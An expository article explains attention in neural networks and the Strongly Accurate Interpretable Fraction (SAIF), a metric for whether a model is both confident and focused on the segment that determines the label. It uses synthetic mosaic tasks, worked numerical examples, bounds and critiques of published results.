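# Measuring whether attention models look at the right evidence: the Strongly Accurate Interpretable Fraction

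## Attention as a choice of where to look

Attention is a component of many neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples. A network with attention gives each part of its input a score and bases its output mainly on the parts that score highest. These parts, called segments, might be the patches of a photograph or the words of a sentence. The scores are easy to inspect, so people often treat them as an explanation of the output. *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2023) introduced the Strongly Accurate Interpretable Fraction (SAIF) to check part of that claim. SAIF is the share of test cases in which a model is both confident in the right answer and strongly focused on the segment that determines it. Here, a model "focuses on" or "looks at" a segment when it gives that segment a high score.

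Attention came out of machine translation. Earlier translation networks compressed a whole sentence into one vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length, and their output got worse as sentences got longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate vector for each word of the source sentence and computed a new weighted mix of those vectors for each word of the translation. Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, applied the idea to captioning photographs. They represented each photograph as a 14 by 14 grid of 196 segments and generated the caption one word at a time. The method spread fast, and by early 2021 de Santana Correia and Colombini could draw on 6,567 papers for *Attention, Please! A Survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning*. The transformer, the design behind current language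 models, relies on many layers of attention.

### From scores to a weighted average

Suppose an input has three segments and the network has scored them 2, 1 and 0. A function called the softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and then divides each result by their total, 11.11. The weights come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For an input with $m$ segments $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and a scoring function $f$, the weight on segment $j$ is

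$$a_j = \frac{e^{f(x_j)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{m} e^{f(x_k)}}$$

and the list of all $m$ weights, $a$, is the attention vector. Only the gaps between scores matter, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. Equal scores give a third each. If the first score rises from 2 to 5 while the others stay put, the first weight climbs to 0.98, and the other two segments share what is left. No weight ever reaches exactly zero.

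The network then uses the weights to average the segments. Each segment is a vector; suppose the three are (4, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the average is about (2.66, 0.31), which is the first segment mixed with some of the other two. With a weight of 0.98 on the first segment, the average is about (3.90, 0.02), which is nearly the first segment, and with equal weights it is (1.33, 0). A second network, the classifier, receives only this average and assigns a probability to each possible answer. Averaging before classifying is called soft attention. Two alternatives, hard attention and marginal-likelihood attention, give the classifier single segments instead.

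### Why the weights look like an explanation

Attention weights are an appealing way to see where a model looks because they are part of the computation that produces the answer, there is one per segment, and they add up to 100%. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights for English sentences and their French translations, inspected the plots by eye, and took them to show which source words mattered most for each French word. In one sentence, "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne", and the weights follow the reversed word order. The weight is on "Area" when the network produces "zone", and then moves back one word at a time. Xu and colleagues also inspected the weights by eye. They laid them over photographs as bright patches, found that the patches matched human intuition very well, and used them to guess why some captions had gone wrong.

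Whether attention falls on the right evidence matters more in medicine. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, suggested that attention weights could point a doctor to the suspicious regions of a tissue slide. They also cited European data-protection law, under which a person should be able to obtain an explanation of an automated decision. Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, say that attention maps are commonly used to justify automated medical decisions, but warn that the maps may highlight irrelevant tissue, or tissue that merely correlates with the diagnosis.

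This appeal rests on the assumption that the segments with high weights are responsible for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, pointed out that nobody, as far as they knew, had formally tested it. In one of their examples, a network gave a scathing film review a score of 0.01, where values near 0 mean "negative", and put a large weight on the word "waste", which looks like a good reason for the score. They then kept the rest of the network fixed, searched for a very different set of weights, and found one that stressed other words, including "was", and still gave an output of 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. The example shows that a network can have a sensible-looking map and a correct output without the map accounting for the output. It does not prove the original map wrong, because the network would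 never have produced the substitute weights by itself.

More recent audits also have mixed results. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) reports three checks on heatmaps from medical vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Every such model failed at least one check, while ordinary chest-X-ray classifiers passed all three. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) studies the detection of faked speech. The attention mechanism tracked what the model depended on in one setting, with a correlation of 0.62, but in another the same mechanism's correlation was −0.28, statistically indistinguishable from zero. It seems necessary to test each model, which requires something to compare its attention weights with.

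### A task with a known right place

One natural way to check a model's attention is to compare the segment it attends to with the segment that determines the answer. Ordinary datasets rarely identify that second segment, and often there isn't a single one. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, first tried to measure focus in image captioning, but decided that too much about the "goodness" of attention was ill-defined there. They instead built an artificial task called selective dependence classification. Each input contains $m$ segments. One of these, the foreground segment, determines the correct label, and the others are background segments that have no effect on it.

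Constructing an example requires a distribution of foreground segments for each of the $C$ classes, $D_1, \dots, D_C$, and a single background distribution $D_0$. The steps are as follows.

1. Draw a position $z$ at random from 1 to $m$. The foreground segment will go there.
2. Draw a class $y$ at random from 1 to $C$.
3. Draw the foreground segment $x_z$ from $D_y$, the distribution for that class.
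4. Fill every other position with an independent draw from $D_0$, whatever the class is.
5. Output the segments and the label $y$, and keep $z$ back.

The fourth step matters most. Because the background comes from the same distribution for every class, the contents of a background segment carry no information about the label. This leaves exactly one right place to look, and the experimenter knows where it is.

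Because the recipe is explicit, one can also calculate how the weights would fall if someone knew all the distributions. Write $p_0(x)$ for the probability density of a segment $x$ under the background distribution, and $\bar p(x)$ for its density averaged over the $C$ foreground distributions. By Bayes' rule, the probability that segment $i$ is the foreground is

$$P(z = i \mid x_1, \dots, x_m) = \frac{\bar p(x_i)/p_0(x_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{m} \bar p(x_k)/p_0(x_k)}$$

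which is a softmax whose scores are the logarithms of these ratios. Take five segments, one of them 20 times as likely to be foreground material as background material, and the other four a fifth as likely. The first gets 20/20.8, or 0.96. So scoring each segment separately and applying a softmax is more than a convenience here: it has the right form for the task. Whether training finds the right scores is another matter.

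### The focus-classify model

Pandey and colleagues paired the task with about the simplest attention network that could solve it, the focus-classify model. It has two parts. The focus model $f$ takes one segment and returns one score. The classification model $g$ takes one vector of the same size as a segment and returns $C$ numbers, one per class. The whole computation is

$$a = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_m)\big), \qquad \tilde{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j x_j, \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}\big(g(\tilde{x})\big)$$

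where $\tilde{x}$ is the weighted average and $s$ is the list of class probabilities. Two entries matter for everything that follows: $a_z$, the weight on the true foreground segment, or foreground focus score, and $s_y$, the probability of the correct class, or true-class score.

Training adjusts $f$ and $g$ together to minimise $-\log s_y$ over the training examples. These contain inputs and labels but not the position $z$, so the objective doesn't directly reward a high $a_z$. The feedback to $f$ is only indirect. If slightly more weight on a segment would have raised the probability of the right class, training raises that segment's score slightly. This signal is weak at first because an untrained focus model gives all segments nearly the same score, which makes each weight close to $1/m$.

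The experimenters placed the foreground themselves and could have supplied its position during training. They withheld it because in most practical uses nobody has marked the relevant part of each input, and the hope is that attention will find it unaided. They use the positions only after training, to read off $a_z$ on held-out examples.

Pandey and colleagues observed that ordinary classifiers, which take all $m$ segments as a single large input instead of splitting the task between $f$ and $g$, did well on the training data but close to random on new examples. They suggested that this happens because shuffling the segments leaves the label unchanged, which is hard to learn from examples alone. The focus-classify model has this property built in, because a weighted average does not depend on the order of its terms.

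### Mosaics of small photographs

For a version with real pictures, both papers from the Madras group use mosaics made from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, divided equally into ten classes. The foreground classes are car, plane and bird, and the background classes are cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A mosaic with five segments might contain a frog, a truck, a bird, a second frog and a horse, and its label would be "bird".

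Krizhevsky specifies in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that the car and truck classes do not overlap: "truck" covers only big trucks, and pickup trucks belong to neither class. The right answer is therefore always well defined when cars are in the foreground and trucks are in the background, though a focus model still has to tell one kind of road vehicle from another in a very small picture.

Pandey and colleagues used nine segments per mosaic and generated 40,000 mosaics, setting aside 10,000 for testing. Vashisht and Ramaswamy trained on 10,000 mosaics, with either five or twenty segments. A random guess at the class is right one time in three in all of these versions, but a random guess at the position is right one time in five with five segments and one time in twenty with twenty. Larger mosaics therefore make the search much harder while leaving the classification task the same.

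Each picture is a vector of 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each pixel, so the weighted average of several pictures is also a picture, like a multiple-exposure photograph. If the bird has a weight of 0.6 and the other four segments have 0.1 each, then $g$ receives a picture in which the bird is fairly strong and the other four segments are faint. Pandey and colleagues also tested a variant that averages the output of an inner layer of the focus network instead of the raw pixels.

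The only clue in the training data that frogs are irrelevant is that they appear about equally often in mosaics labelled "car", "plane" and "bird". With twenty segments per mosaic, ten thousand mosaics need 190,000 background pictures. The seven background classes contain only 42,000, so each picture appears more than four times on average, generally under more than one label.

### A neighbouring problem, and real data

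Selective dependence classification is close to multiple-instance learning, where the input is a "bag" of instances, each with a hidden label of 0 or 1, and the bag is positive if at least one instance has label 1. For example, a slide of tissue is positive if any patch of it is cancerous. Ilse and colleagues solve this problem with the same scores, softmax and weighted average. But in selective dependence classification exactly one foreground segment is always present, and the task is to identify its class rather than to detect whether any foreground is present. In multiple-instance learning, a negative bag has no right place to look and a positive bag may have several, so $a_z$ has no clear meaning for either.

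Adding more classes does not close the gap. Chraki and colleagues use a four-class benchmark of handwritten digits, in which a bag belongs to class 1 if it contains an 8 but no 9, class 2 if it contains a 9 but no 8, class 3 if it contains both, and class 0 if it contains neither. Class 3 depends on two instances jointly, and class 0 on the absence of both digits.

Real images and texts seldom satisfy the assumptions of selective dependence classification. Pandey and colleagues call the task "cartoon-like" and do not expect image patches to satisfy them. They defend it as a tool for studying the components of attention, which seems fair because when the weight lands on the wrong segment of a mosaic, the cause cannot be an ambiguous photograph or an annotator's mistake.

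Still, real tasks and networks differ greatly from the focus-classify model. Planes in photographs tend to have sky around them, so the background carries information about the label. In language, one segment is often not enough. Bahdanau and colleagues give the example of "the man", which becomes "l'homme" in French. The translation of "the" depends on the following word, since the article could otherwise be "le", "la" or "les", and they consider soft attention's ability to spread its weight over both words a strength. Their network also differs from the focus-classify model in a less visible way. Its vector for each word already contains information about the rest of the sentence, so a large weight on one word also gives weight to information from the others.

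## How a model can be right while looking in the wrong place

Training rewards a focus-classify model only for right answers, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee good focus. Pandey and colleagues produced three small models that all reached 100% accuracy but ranked a background segment first in roughly three mosaics out of ten.

### The focus-true rate

The focus-true rate (FT) is the share of cases in which the foreground segment gets the highest score of all segments. With the foreground at position $z$,

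$$\mathrm{FT} = P\Big(f(x_z) > \max_{j \neq z} f(x_j)\Big)$$

where the probability is over new mosaics made by the same recipe. To estimate it, one counts the successes on held-out mosaics. The classifier plays no part. If the scores have nothing to do with which segment is the foreground, every segment is equally likely to come out on top, so the chance level is $1/m$, or 11% with nine segments.

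A narrow win counts as much as a wide one. With nine segments, a weight of 0.12 on the foreground and 0.11 on each of the others is a success, although 88% of the average is background. (SAIF deals with this by setting a threshold.)

The model's answer in each test case is also either right or wrong, which makes four possible outcomes. FT is the share of cases with the right focus, and accuracy is the share with the right answer. A model with 90% accuracy and 70% FT could get both the focus and the answer right in anywhere from 60% to 70% of cases, so it is better to count the four outcomes directly. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) uses the same four-way count for current models that take both images and text.

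Pandey and colleagues trained their three models with soft attention, each on 200 mosaics of artificial data. Each mosaic has nine segments, and every segment is a point in the plane, so one can plot what the focus model and the classifier do.

### One class passes for background

The first experiment has three classes, and both the focus model and the classifier are linear. The focus model scores a segment by adding its two coordinates. Foreground segments of classes 1 and 3 therefore score higher than background segments, but those of class 2 often score lower.

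A made-up example shows how every answer can still be correct. The background segments lie close to (0, 0), and the foreground segments of classes 1, 2 and 3 are at (4, 0), (3, −4) and (0, 4). A class 1 segment scores 4, while the eight background segments score about 0, so it gets a weight of 0.87 and the weighted average is about (3.49, 0). For class 3, the average is about (0, 3.49). A class 2 segment scores −1 and gets a weight of only 0.04, while each background segment gets 0.12, so the average is nearly pure background, at about (0.13, −0.18). But no other class produces an average near the origin, so the classifier can label everything there as class 2. Accuracy is 100% and FT is 67%.

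This works because every mosaic contains exactly one foreground segment, from a fixed list of classes. If there is no sign of class 1 or class 3, the segment must be class 2. The trick fails if some mosaics have no foreground, since these would give the same average as class 2. In this example, the model can use it for only one class, because a second class with almost no weight would also land near the origin.

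With the coordinates above, the score $2x_1 + x_2$ would have been a good solution, since it gives the three foreground classes 8, 2 and 4, all above the background. Pandey and colleagues also note that linear models with 100% accuracy and 100% FT existed for their data, but that gradient descent, which adjusts the model step by step to reduce its loss, didn't reach one. Their example is an attention map that attributes the answer "dog" to a patch of blue sky.

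Reasoning by elimination also occurs outside toy data. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) found in *What is Missing?* that image classifiers commonly use the absence of something as evidence. For example, a network may become more confident in "Irish setter" because the snout of another breed is missing. Standard attribution maps, which mark the parts of an image that contributed to an output, cannot mark a snout that isn't there. Attention weights have the same limitation, and because they sum to 1, some part of the input must receive weight even when the evidence is an absence.

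In text, a model's choice of where to put attention weight can itself encode the answer. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, added four filler tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every film review in a dataset. Their model computed its attention from the whole review but could place weight only on the first five tokens and the fillers. On the training data, a version that summed the weighted words put 68% of its weight on "A" for positive reviews and 93% on the other three fillers for negative ones. All four fillers appear in every review, so their presence is not evidence of sentiment. The attention layer had already classified the review and encoded the result in its choice of filler. A focus-classify model has less scope for this because it scores each segment independently of the rest.

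### No linear focus model can work

The second experiment again has three classes and two linear models, but here no linear score separates the foreground from the background. Moving class 2 from (3, −4) to (−4, −4) in the example above creates this situation, because the three foreground classes then surround the background. A linear score rises in one direction and falls in the opposite one, so it can't be higher for all three classes than for the background between them.

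The old score, $x_1 + x_2$, still gives correct answers every time. A class 2 segment now scores −8 and gets almost no weight, which leaves the average at the origin, where the classifier predicts class 2. Pandey and colleagues describe this as two errors that cancel out. The focus model gives background more weight than class 2, and the classifier treats background as a sign of class 2. Their trained model had 100% accuracy and about 67% FT, just as in the first experiment.

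This is possible because the focus model is too simple for the task. No better linear focus model existed for training to find, but a nonlinear score would work. For example, the squared distance from the origin is 16, 32 and 16 for the three foreground classes and about 0 for the background. A more flexible focus model might therefore fix this failure, whereas in the first experiment the model was already flexible enough and training still went wrong.

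### The plain average is enough

In the third experiment, Pandey and colleagues used six classes, a linear focus model and a more powerful classifier (a small two-layer neural network). An untrained focus model assigns nearly equal weights, here about one ninth each, and in some datasets these are enough for the classifier to identify the class.

With the original coordinates and equal weights, the three averages are about (0.44, 0), (0.33, −0.44) and (0, 0.44), plus the contribution of the eight background segments. If background segments scatter around the origin with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each coordinate, their contribution to the average has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{8}/9$, or about $0.31\sigma$. For $\sigma = 0.1$ that is 0.03, while the averages are at least 0.46 apart, so a classifier can easily tell them apart. For $\sigma = 2$ it is 0.63, and the classes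 overlap. The failure therefore requires a background that varies little compared with the differences between classes, and a classifier that can detect those differences after dilution.

Pandey and colleagues point out that a good focus model existed here too, since $-x_1$ would have worked. But the classifier learned to separate the averages before the focus model was any good. After training, the focus model tended to score background above foreground for three of the six classes. Its FT was still about 70%, so it can't have done this every time. If it was always right for the other three classes, it was right about 40% of the time for these three.

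Some evidence from text suggests that a classifier can learn before its attention does. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021) found that a model could learn which words matter for the output without trained attention. But attention learned much less well when everything except the attention layer was frozen at random values.

To check whether a dataset allows this failure, one can fix all the weights at $1/m$ and see whether performance drops. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) applied this check to a set of text classification tasks and found that attention gave little or no improvement on three of them. *SPD-MetaFormer is what you need for small-data brain decoding* (2026) did the same for two attention models that classify brain recordings, on three datasets each, and average performance changed by at most 0.36 percentage points. The learned weights in those models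 were already close to uniform. When a model performs about as well with uniform weights, its accuracy is not evidence of good focus, although its focus is not necessarily bad.

### Why more training doesn't help

Pandey and colleagues tracked the four outcomes during training. All three models reached similar final results, though the one that used elimination took much longer. The table compares these results with pure guessing.

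| Outcome | Guessing (three classes, nine segments) | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Focus right, answer right | 3.7% | about 70% |
| Focus wrong, answer right | 29.6% | about 30% |
| Focus right, answer wrong | 7.4% | 0% |
| Focus wrong, answer wrong | 59.3% | 0% |

Both kinds of wrong answer disappear, but right answers with the wrong focus remain. At the end, these right answers make up about the same share as under guessing, but they are no longer due to luck.

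The gradient shows why they persist. It measures how the loss responds to a small change in the score of segment $j$, and for soft attention it is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log s_y)}{\partial f(x_j)} = -a_j \sum_{k=1}^{C} \big(\mathbf{1}[k=y] - s_k\big)\,(x_j - \tilde{x}) \cdot \nabla g_k(\tilde{x})$$

Here $s_k$ is the probability of class $k$, and $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Once the model gives the correct class a probability near 1, every bracket in the sum is near zero, and so is the whole gradient, whichever segment has the weight. The gradient is large enough to change the focus model only while the answers are uncertain, and in all three experiments the classifier removed that uncertainty first.

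A different problem affects models that pass only a selected part of the input to the classifier. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) illustrates it with a text of two sentences, one more informative than the other. If the selector and the classifier both settle on the more informative sentence, each gets a payoff of −1. If both settle on the other sentence, each gets −2. If they settle on different sentences, the payoff is −10 or −20. A pair that starts on the less informative sentence therefore stays there, because neither part can improve its payoff by switching alone.

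Soft attention is less prone to this because the classifier always receives a little of every part of the input. But the same paper shows that soft attention's best solution can give more weight to the worse sentence, because a mixture of the two contains more information than either one.

Selection can create a link between irrelevant material and the label. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on randomly chosen tenths of beer reviews and got about 95% accuracy on the training data. A classifier trained on the full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, which suggests that the fragments held little real information. The high accuracy didn't carry over to new reviews, so this was partly ordinary overfitting. The three models of Pandey and colleagues are more troubling in this respect, because their answers would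 not reveal the problem.

### From accuracy to focus, premise by premise

The argument that an accurate model must be well focused starts from the premise that only the foreground segment determines the label, which is true by construction in selective dependence classification. An accurate model must therefore get information from the foreground. This is true even of the model that works by elimination, because replacing its class 2 segment with a class 1 segment changes its answer.

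This information can reach the classifier even if the foreground doesn't have the highest weight, so the next step of the argument is false. A weight of one ninth was enough in the six-class experiment, and under elimination the useful information is that nothing else stood out. The last step also fails, because training won't necessarily find good focus just because it helps accuracy. The focus model may be unable to produce good focus, or training may reach 100% accuracy without it.

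Part of the argument can be rescued for hard attention, where the classifier receives only the top-scoring segment. Its right answers come from two sources. In some cases the selected segment is the foreground, which happens with probability FT. In the rest it is the highest-scoring background segment, whose contents are independent of the label, so the classifier's answer to it matches the label with probability $1/C$. Therefore

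$$\text{accuracy} \le \mathrm{FT} + \frac{1}{C}$$

With three classes, perfect accuracy requires an FT of at least 67%, which is exactly what elimination gives. With ten classes, it requires at least 90%.

Two of Pandey and colleagues' own results exceed this bound. On a larger set of two-dimensional data with three classes, they report a hard-attention model with 97.3% accuracy and 12.1% FT, barely above the chance level of 11.1%. At that FT, accuracy could not exceed about 45%. The other result is a hard-attention model with 84.9% accuracy and 10.6% FT. Either some of these figures are wrong or the test procedure wasn't the one the paper describes. The discrepancy matters because Pandey and colleagues cite the poor results on this dataset when they conclude that hard attention is unsuitable for most practical applications.

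In some settings, training provably finds the right place. Marion, Berthier and colleagues (2024), in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*, study a task in which one hidden word determines a numerical output and a linear function of the input reveals the word's position. They prove that a simplified attention layer learns this structure. Vashisht and Ramaswamy have a similar result for a version of the mosaic task in which every foreground class is a single fixed vector, at right angles to the other classes and to the background. These conditions are strong, and ordinary data is rarely guaranteed to meet them.

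A model's accuracy can be a poor guide to whether it attends to the right evidence. In *Is Attention Interpretation?*, Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022) built nine multiple-instance tasks with known key instances and retrained each of the five most accurate model designs 100 times per task. They scored how well attention ranked key instances above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In seven of the nine tasks, the correlation between accuracy and this score was between −0.03 and 0.12. On the simplest task, every run reached 100% validation accuracy, yet the scores of one design's best and worst runs differed by 0.74. Most of the accurate models had reasonable attention, but one can't identify the minority that didn't from their accuracy. Many of the instances in these bags were key instances, which probably makes it easier to answer correctly without careful focus.

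Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026), in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, trained attention models to detect injury or disease in CT scans of the head, chest and abdomen, using one label per scan. They then compared the attention weights with radiologists' labels for individual slices. A fixed bell curve centred on the middle slice, which ignores the image, located the relevant slices better than the existing attention methods did. The bell curve did well because the relevant slices tend to be near the middle. A doctor deciding which slices to check would often have done better to start in the middle than to follow the attention weights.

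### The right place and the wrong answer

The opposite failure, right focus with a wrong answer, points to a problem in the classifier or the averaging. Suppose the focus model ranks the bird first in a mosaic, but the classifier answers "plane". Giving the classifier the bird picture alone can show the cause. If it still answers "plane", it can't recognise this bird, and better focus won't help. If it now answers "bird", the other segments spoiled the average, which can easily happen when the foreground ranks first with a weight of only 0.12.

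Wrong answers despite correct focus disappeared by the end of training in the two-dimensional experiments, but they are common elsewhere. One of Pandey and colleagues' hard-attention models for photo mosaics had an FT of 86.5% and an accuracy of 74.5%, so it must have found the right picture and misclassified it in at least 12% of cases. *Sea-Net* (2026) reports that models classifying time series make some errors while attending to the right stretch of data, and others without ever finding the telltale pattern. In *TRACE* (2026), current audio models focused on the right sounds but leaned towards the wrong answer in 24% to 39% of all cases.

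## The Strongly Accurate Interpretable Fraction

FT and accuracy both reduce a test case to a yes or a no, so they don't distinguish narrow or low-confidence successes from clear ones. Vashisht and Ramaswamy kept the two underlying scores, the foreground focus score $a_z$ and the true-class score $s_y$, and plotted them against each other for a whole test set. SAIF is the fraction of test cases that fall in one cell of that plot.

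### The focus-prediction heat map

Each test case gives a pair $(a_z, s_y)$, with both scores between 0 and 1. The focus-prediction heat map is a five-by-five grid, with $a_z$ increasing from left to right and $s_y$ from bottom to top. Each cell shows the share of test cases whose pair falls inside it, so the map is a joint histogram of the two scores.

Take ten made-up test cases from a model with five segments and three classes:

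(0.95, 0.97), (0.90, 0.99), (0.85, 0.60), (0.70, 0.95), (0.55, 0.92), (0.52, 0.90), (0.30, 0.88), (0.10, 0.93), (0.92, 0.30), (0.15, 0.20)

They produce this heat map, in which a score on a boundary goes into the lower cell:

| $s_y$ \ $a_z$ | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8–1 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
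| 0.2–0.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 0–0.2 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The top-right cell contains the cases with strong focus and a confident right answer. A perfect model would have all its cases there, but this one has 20%.

In the top-left corner, the model is confident in the right answer but puts almost no weight on the foreground, as with (0.10, 0.93). The model that worked by elimination falls in this corner on its class 2 mosaics, where it gave the foreground a weight of only 0.04. In the bottom-right corner, the model puts nearly all its weight on the foreground, but the classifier gives the correct class a probability below 0.2. The pair (0.92, 0.30) falls just above this corner. Both scores are low in the bottom-left corner, and the heat map can't show whether better focus would have corrected those answers.

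Four of the ten pairs are in the middle three columns, away from the corners. In these cases, the model has spread its weight across segments instead of concentrating it on one.

### The formula, worked through

For $n$ test cases, with a threshold $\tau_a$ for focus and a threshold $\tau_s$ for the answer,

$$\mathrm{SAIF}(\tau_a, \tau_s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[a_z^{(i)} > \tau_a \ \text{and}\ s_y^{(i)} > \tau_s\big]$$

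where the bracket is 1 if both conditions hold for case $i$ and 0 otherwise. Vashisht and Ramaswamy set both thresholds to 0.8, except for image captions, where they use 0.3. "Interpretable" has a narrow meaning in the name: it refers only to a high weight on the true foreground.

Eight of the ten answers in the example are right, so accuracy is 80%. The other two have $s_y$ at 0.30 and 0.20, and with three classes, a probability below one third means that another class has a higher one. The foreground must have the highest weight in the seven cases with $a_z$ above 0.5. It can't have the highest weight when $a_z$ is 0.10 or 0.15, since both are below the average weight of 0.2. In the remaining case, $a_z$ is 0.30, which may or may not be the highest weight. If we suppose that another segment got 0.40, FT is 70%.

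SAIF is 20% because only two of the ten pairs have both scores above 0.8. If both thresholds drop to 0.5, six pairs pass and SAIF is 60%. These six are exactly the cases with the right focus and the right answer. Of the four that pass at 0.5 but fail at 0.8, three have $a_z$ between 0.52 and 0.70, and the other has strong focus but an $s_y$ of 0.60.

As with FT and accuracy, separate figures for focus and confidence don't determine the joint figure. In the example, 40% of cases have $a_z$ above 0.8 and 70% have $s_y$ above 0.8. Those percentages are consistent with any SAIF from 10% to 40%.

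The number of segments also affects how hard a threshold is to pass. Suppose the $m-1$ background segments all have the same score and the foreground segment's score is higher by $d$. The foreground then gets a weight of $e^d/(e^d + m - 1)$, which is above 0.8 only if $d$ is greater than $\ln(4(m-1))$. The required lead is 2.8 with five segments, 4.3 with twenty and 6.7 with 196. A model's SAIF may therefore fall as mosaics get larger partly because the same threshold requires a larger lead, even if the model ranks the segments just as well.

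### Why SAIF cannot exceed accuracy or FT

If $a_z$ is above 0.5, all the other segments together have less than 0.5, so none of them can outrank the foreground. The same argument applies to the class probabilities. If $s_y$ is above 0.5, no other class can have a higher probability, and the answer is right. Every case that counts towards SAIF therefore also counts towards FT and accuracy, provided that both thresholds are at least 0.5:

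$$\mathrm{SAIF}(\tau_a, \tau_s) \le \min(\text{accuracy}, \mathrm{FT}) \quad \text{for } \tau_a, \tau_s \ge 0.5$$

The guarantee no longer holds when the thresholds are below 0.5. With both thresholds at 0.25, eight of the ten example cases pass, so SAIF is 80% and exceeds the FT of 70%. The eight include (0.30, 0.88), where another segment outscored the foreground, and (0.92, 0.30), where the answer is wrong. SAIF therefore counts some cases that are not strongly accurate and some that are not interpretable.

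The bound also gives a quick check on published figures, and one of Vashisht and Ramaswamy's own results fails it. For mosaics of five segments from CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, they report that hybrid attention (soft attention followed by hard attention) had a SAIF of 83.2% and an accuracy of 80.0%. At thresholds of 0.8, this is impossible if both figures describe the same model, test cases and prediction procedure. Their preprint gives the same two numbers. Soft attention's accuracy in the same row is also 83.2%, so this could be a copying error, or they may have calculated SAIF and accuracy in different ways.

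### SAIF as a share of right answers

Dividing SAIF by accuracy gives the share of correct answers that also have strong focus and high confidence. For the ten example cases, this is 20%/80%, or 25%.

The ratio of SAIF to accuracy is useful when models differ in accuracy. On CIFAR-10 mosaics with five segments, Vashisht and Ramaswamy report nearly the same SAIF for hard attention (37.8%) and soft attention (37.1%). But hard attention was right in 63.3% of cases and soft attention in 75.3%, so the ratios are 60% and 49%. When the hard-attention model was right, it was more likely than the soft-attention model to combine strong focus with confidence.

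An inaccurate model can still have a high ratio. For example, a model with 10% accuracy and 9% SAIF has a ratio of 90%. The ratio also falls when the model gives right answers with low confidence, even if its focus is fine, as in the pair (0.85, 0.60). To measure focus alone, one can divide SAIF by the share of cases with $s_y$ above 0.8 instead of by accuracy. Seven of the example cases meet that condition and two of those have strong focus, which gives 29%.

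### How precise is a SAIF value?

SAIF is a proportion, so its sampling error is easy to estimate. If the true value is $p$ and the $n$ test cases are independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a range of about two standard errors either side of the measured value will usually contain the true one. For a SAIF of 40%, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points with 100 cases, 1.5 with 1,000 and 0.5 with 10,000. With the ten cases above it would be 13 points for a SAIF of 20%, and the formula is only a rough guide for so few.

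Pandey and colleagues tested on 10,000 mosaics. If two models had SAIF values of 37.8% and 37.1% on separate test sets of that size, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points, as large as the difference. Testing both models on the same cases is better, because an unusually hard set then affects both. *Bactrainus* (2025), a paper on question answering, compares two versions of a language model on the same 7,402 questions. It uses a paired bootstrap, which draws a new set of questions from the old one at random, with repeats, and recalculates the difference. The spread of the differences over 4,000 draws shows how much the result depends on the choice of questions.

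Mosaics are not fully independent either. CIFAR-10 has only 18,000 photographs of cars, planes and birds, so a set of 10,000 mosaics will generally use some of them as the foreground more than once. A model that misses a particular bird in one mosaic will probably miss it in another, so the true error is somewhat larger than the formula gives.

None of this covers the variation between training runs, which can be much larger, as Haab and colleagues found when they retrained the same designs 100 times. Vashisht and Ramaswamy report no error bars. In their appendix, they mention using "the 12 random seed" for every experiment, which could mean twelve runs or a single run with seed 12.

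### Does SAIF just reward confidence?

The main objection to SAIF is that a model can improve its score by becoming more confident, without getting any better at finding the foreground. Suppose a model with five segments gives the foreground a weight of 0.70 and the others 0.075 each. Doubling all its focus scores squares the weights before they are rescaled to sum to 1, so the foreground's new weight is

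$$\frac{0.70^2}{0.70^2 + 4 \times 0.075^2} = \frac{0.49}{0.5125} \approx 0.96$$

The ranking is the same as before, but this case now passes the threshold of 0.8.

The effect on a whole test set can be large. In the ten example cases, if the background weights are equal whenever the foreground ranks first, doubling the focus scores raises foreground weights of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.52 to 0.96, 0.86 and 0.82. If the answers stay the same, SAIF rises from 20% to 50%, while FT and accuracy don't change. With hard attention, the answers would stay the same because the classifier receives the top-scoring segment whatever its weight. With soft attention, the doubling would also change the weighted average, which could change the answer. Doubling the classifier's outputs before the softmax can raise SAIF too. If the two wrong classes have 0.20 each, this raises an $s_y$ of 0.60 to 0.82, which would bring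 SAIF to 60%.

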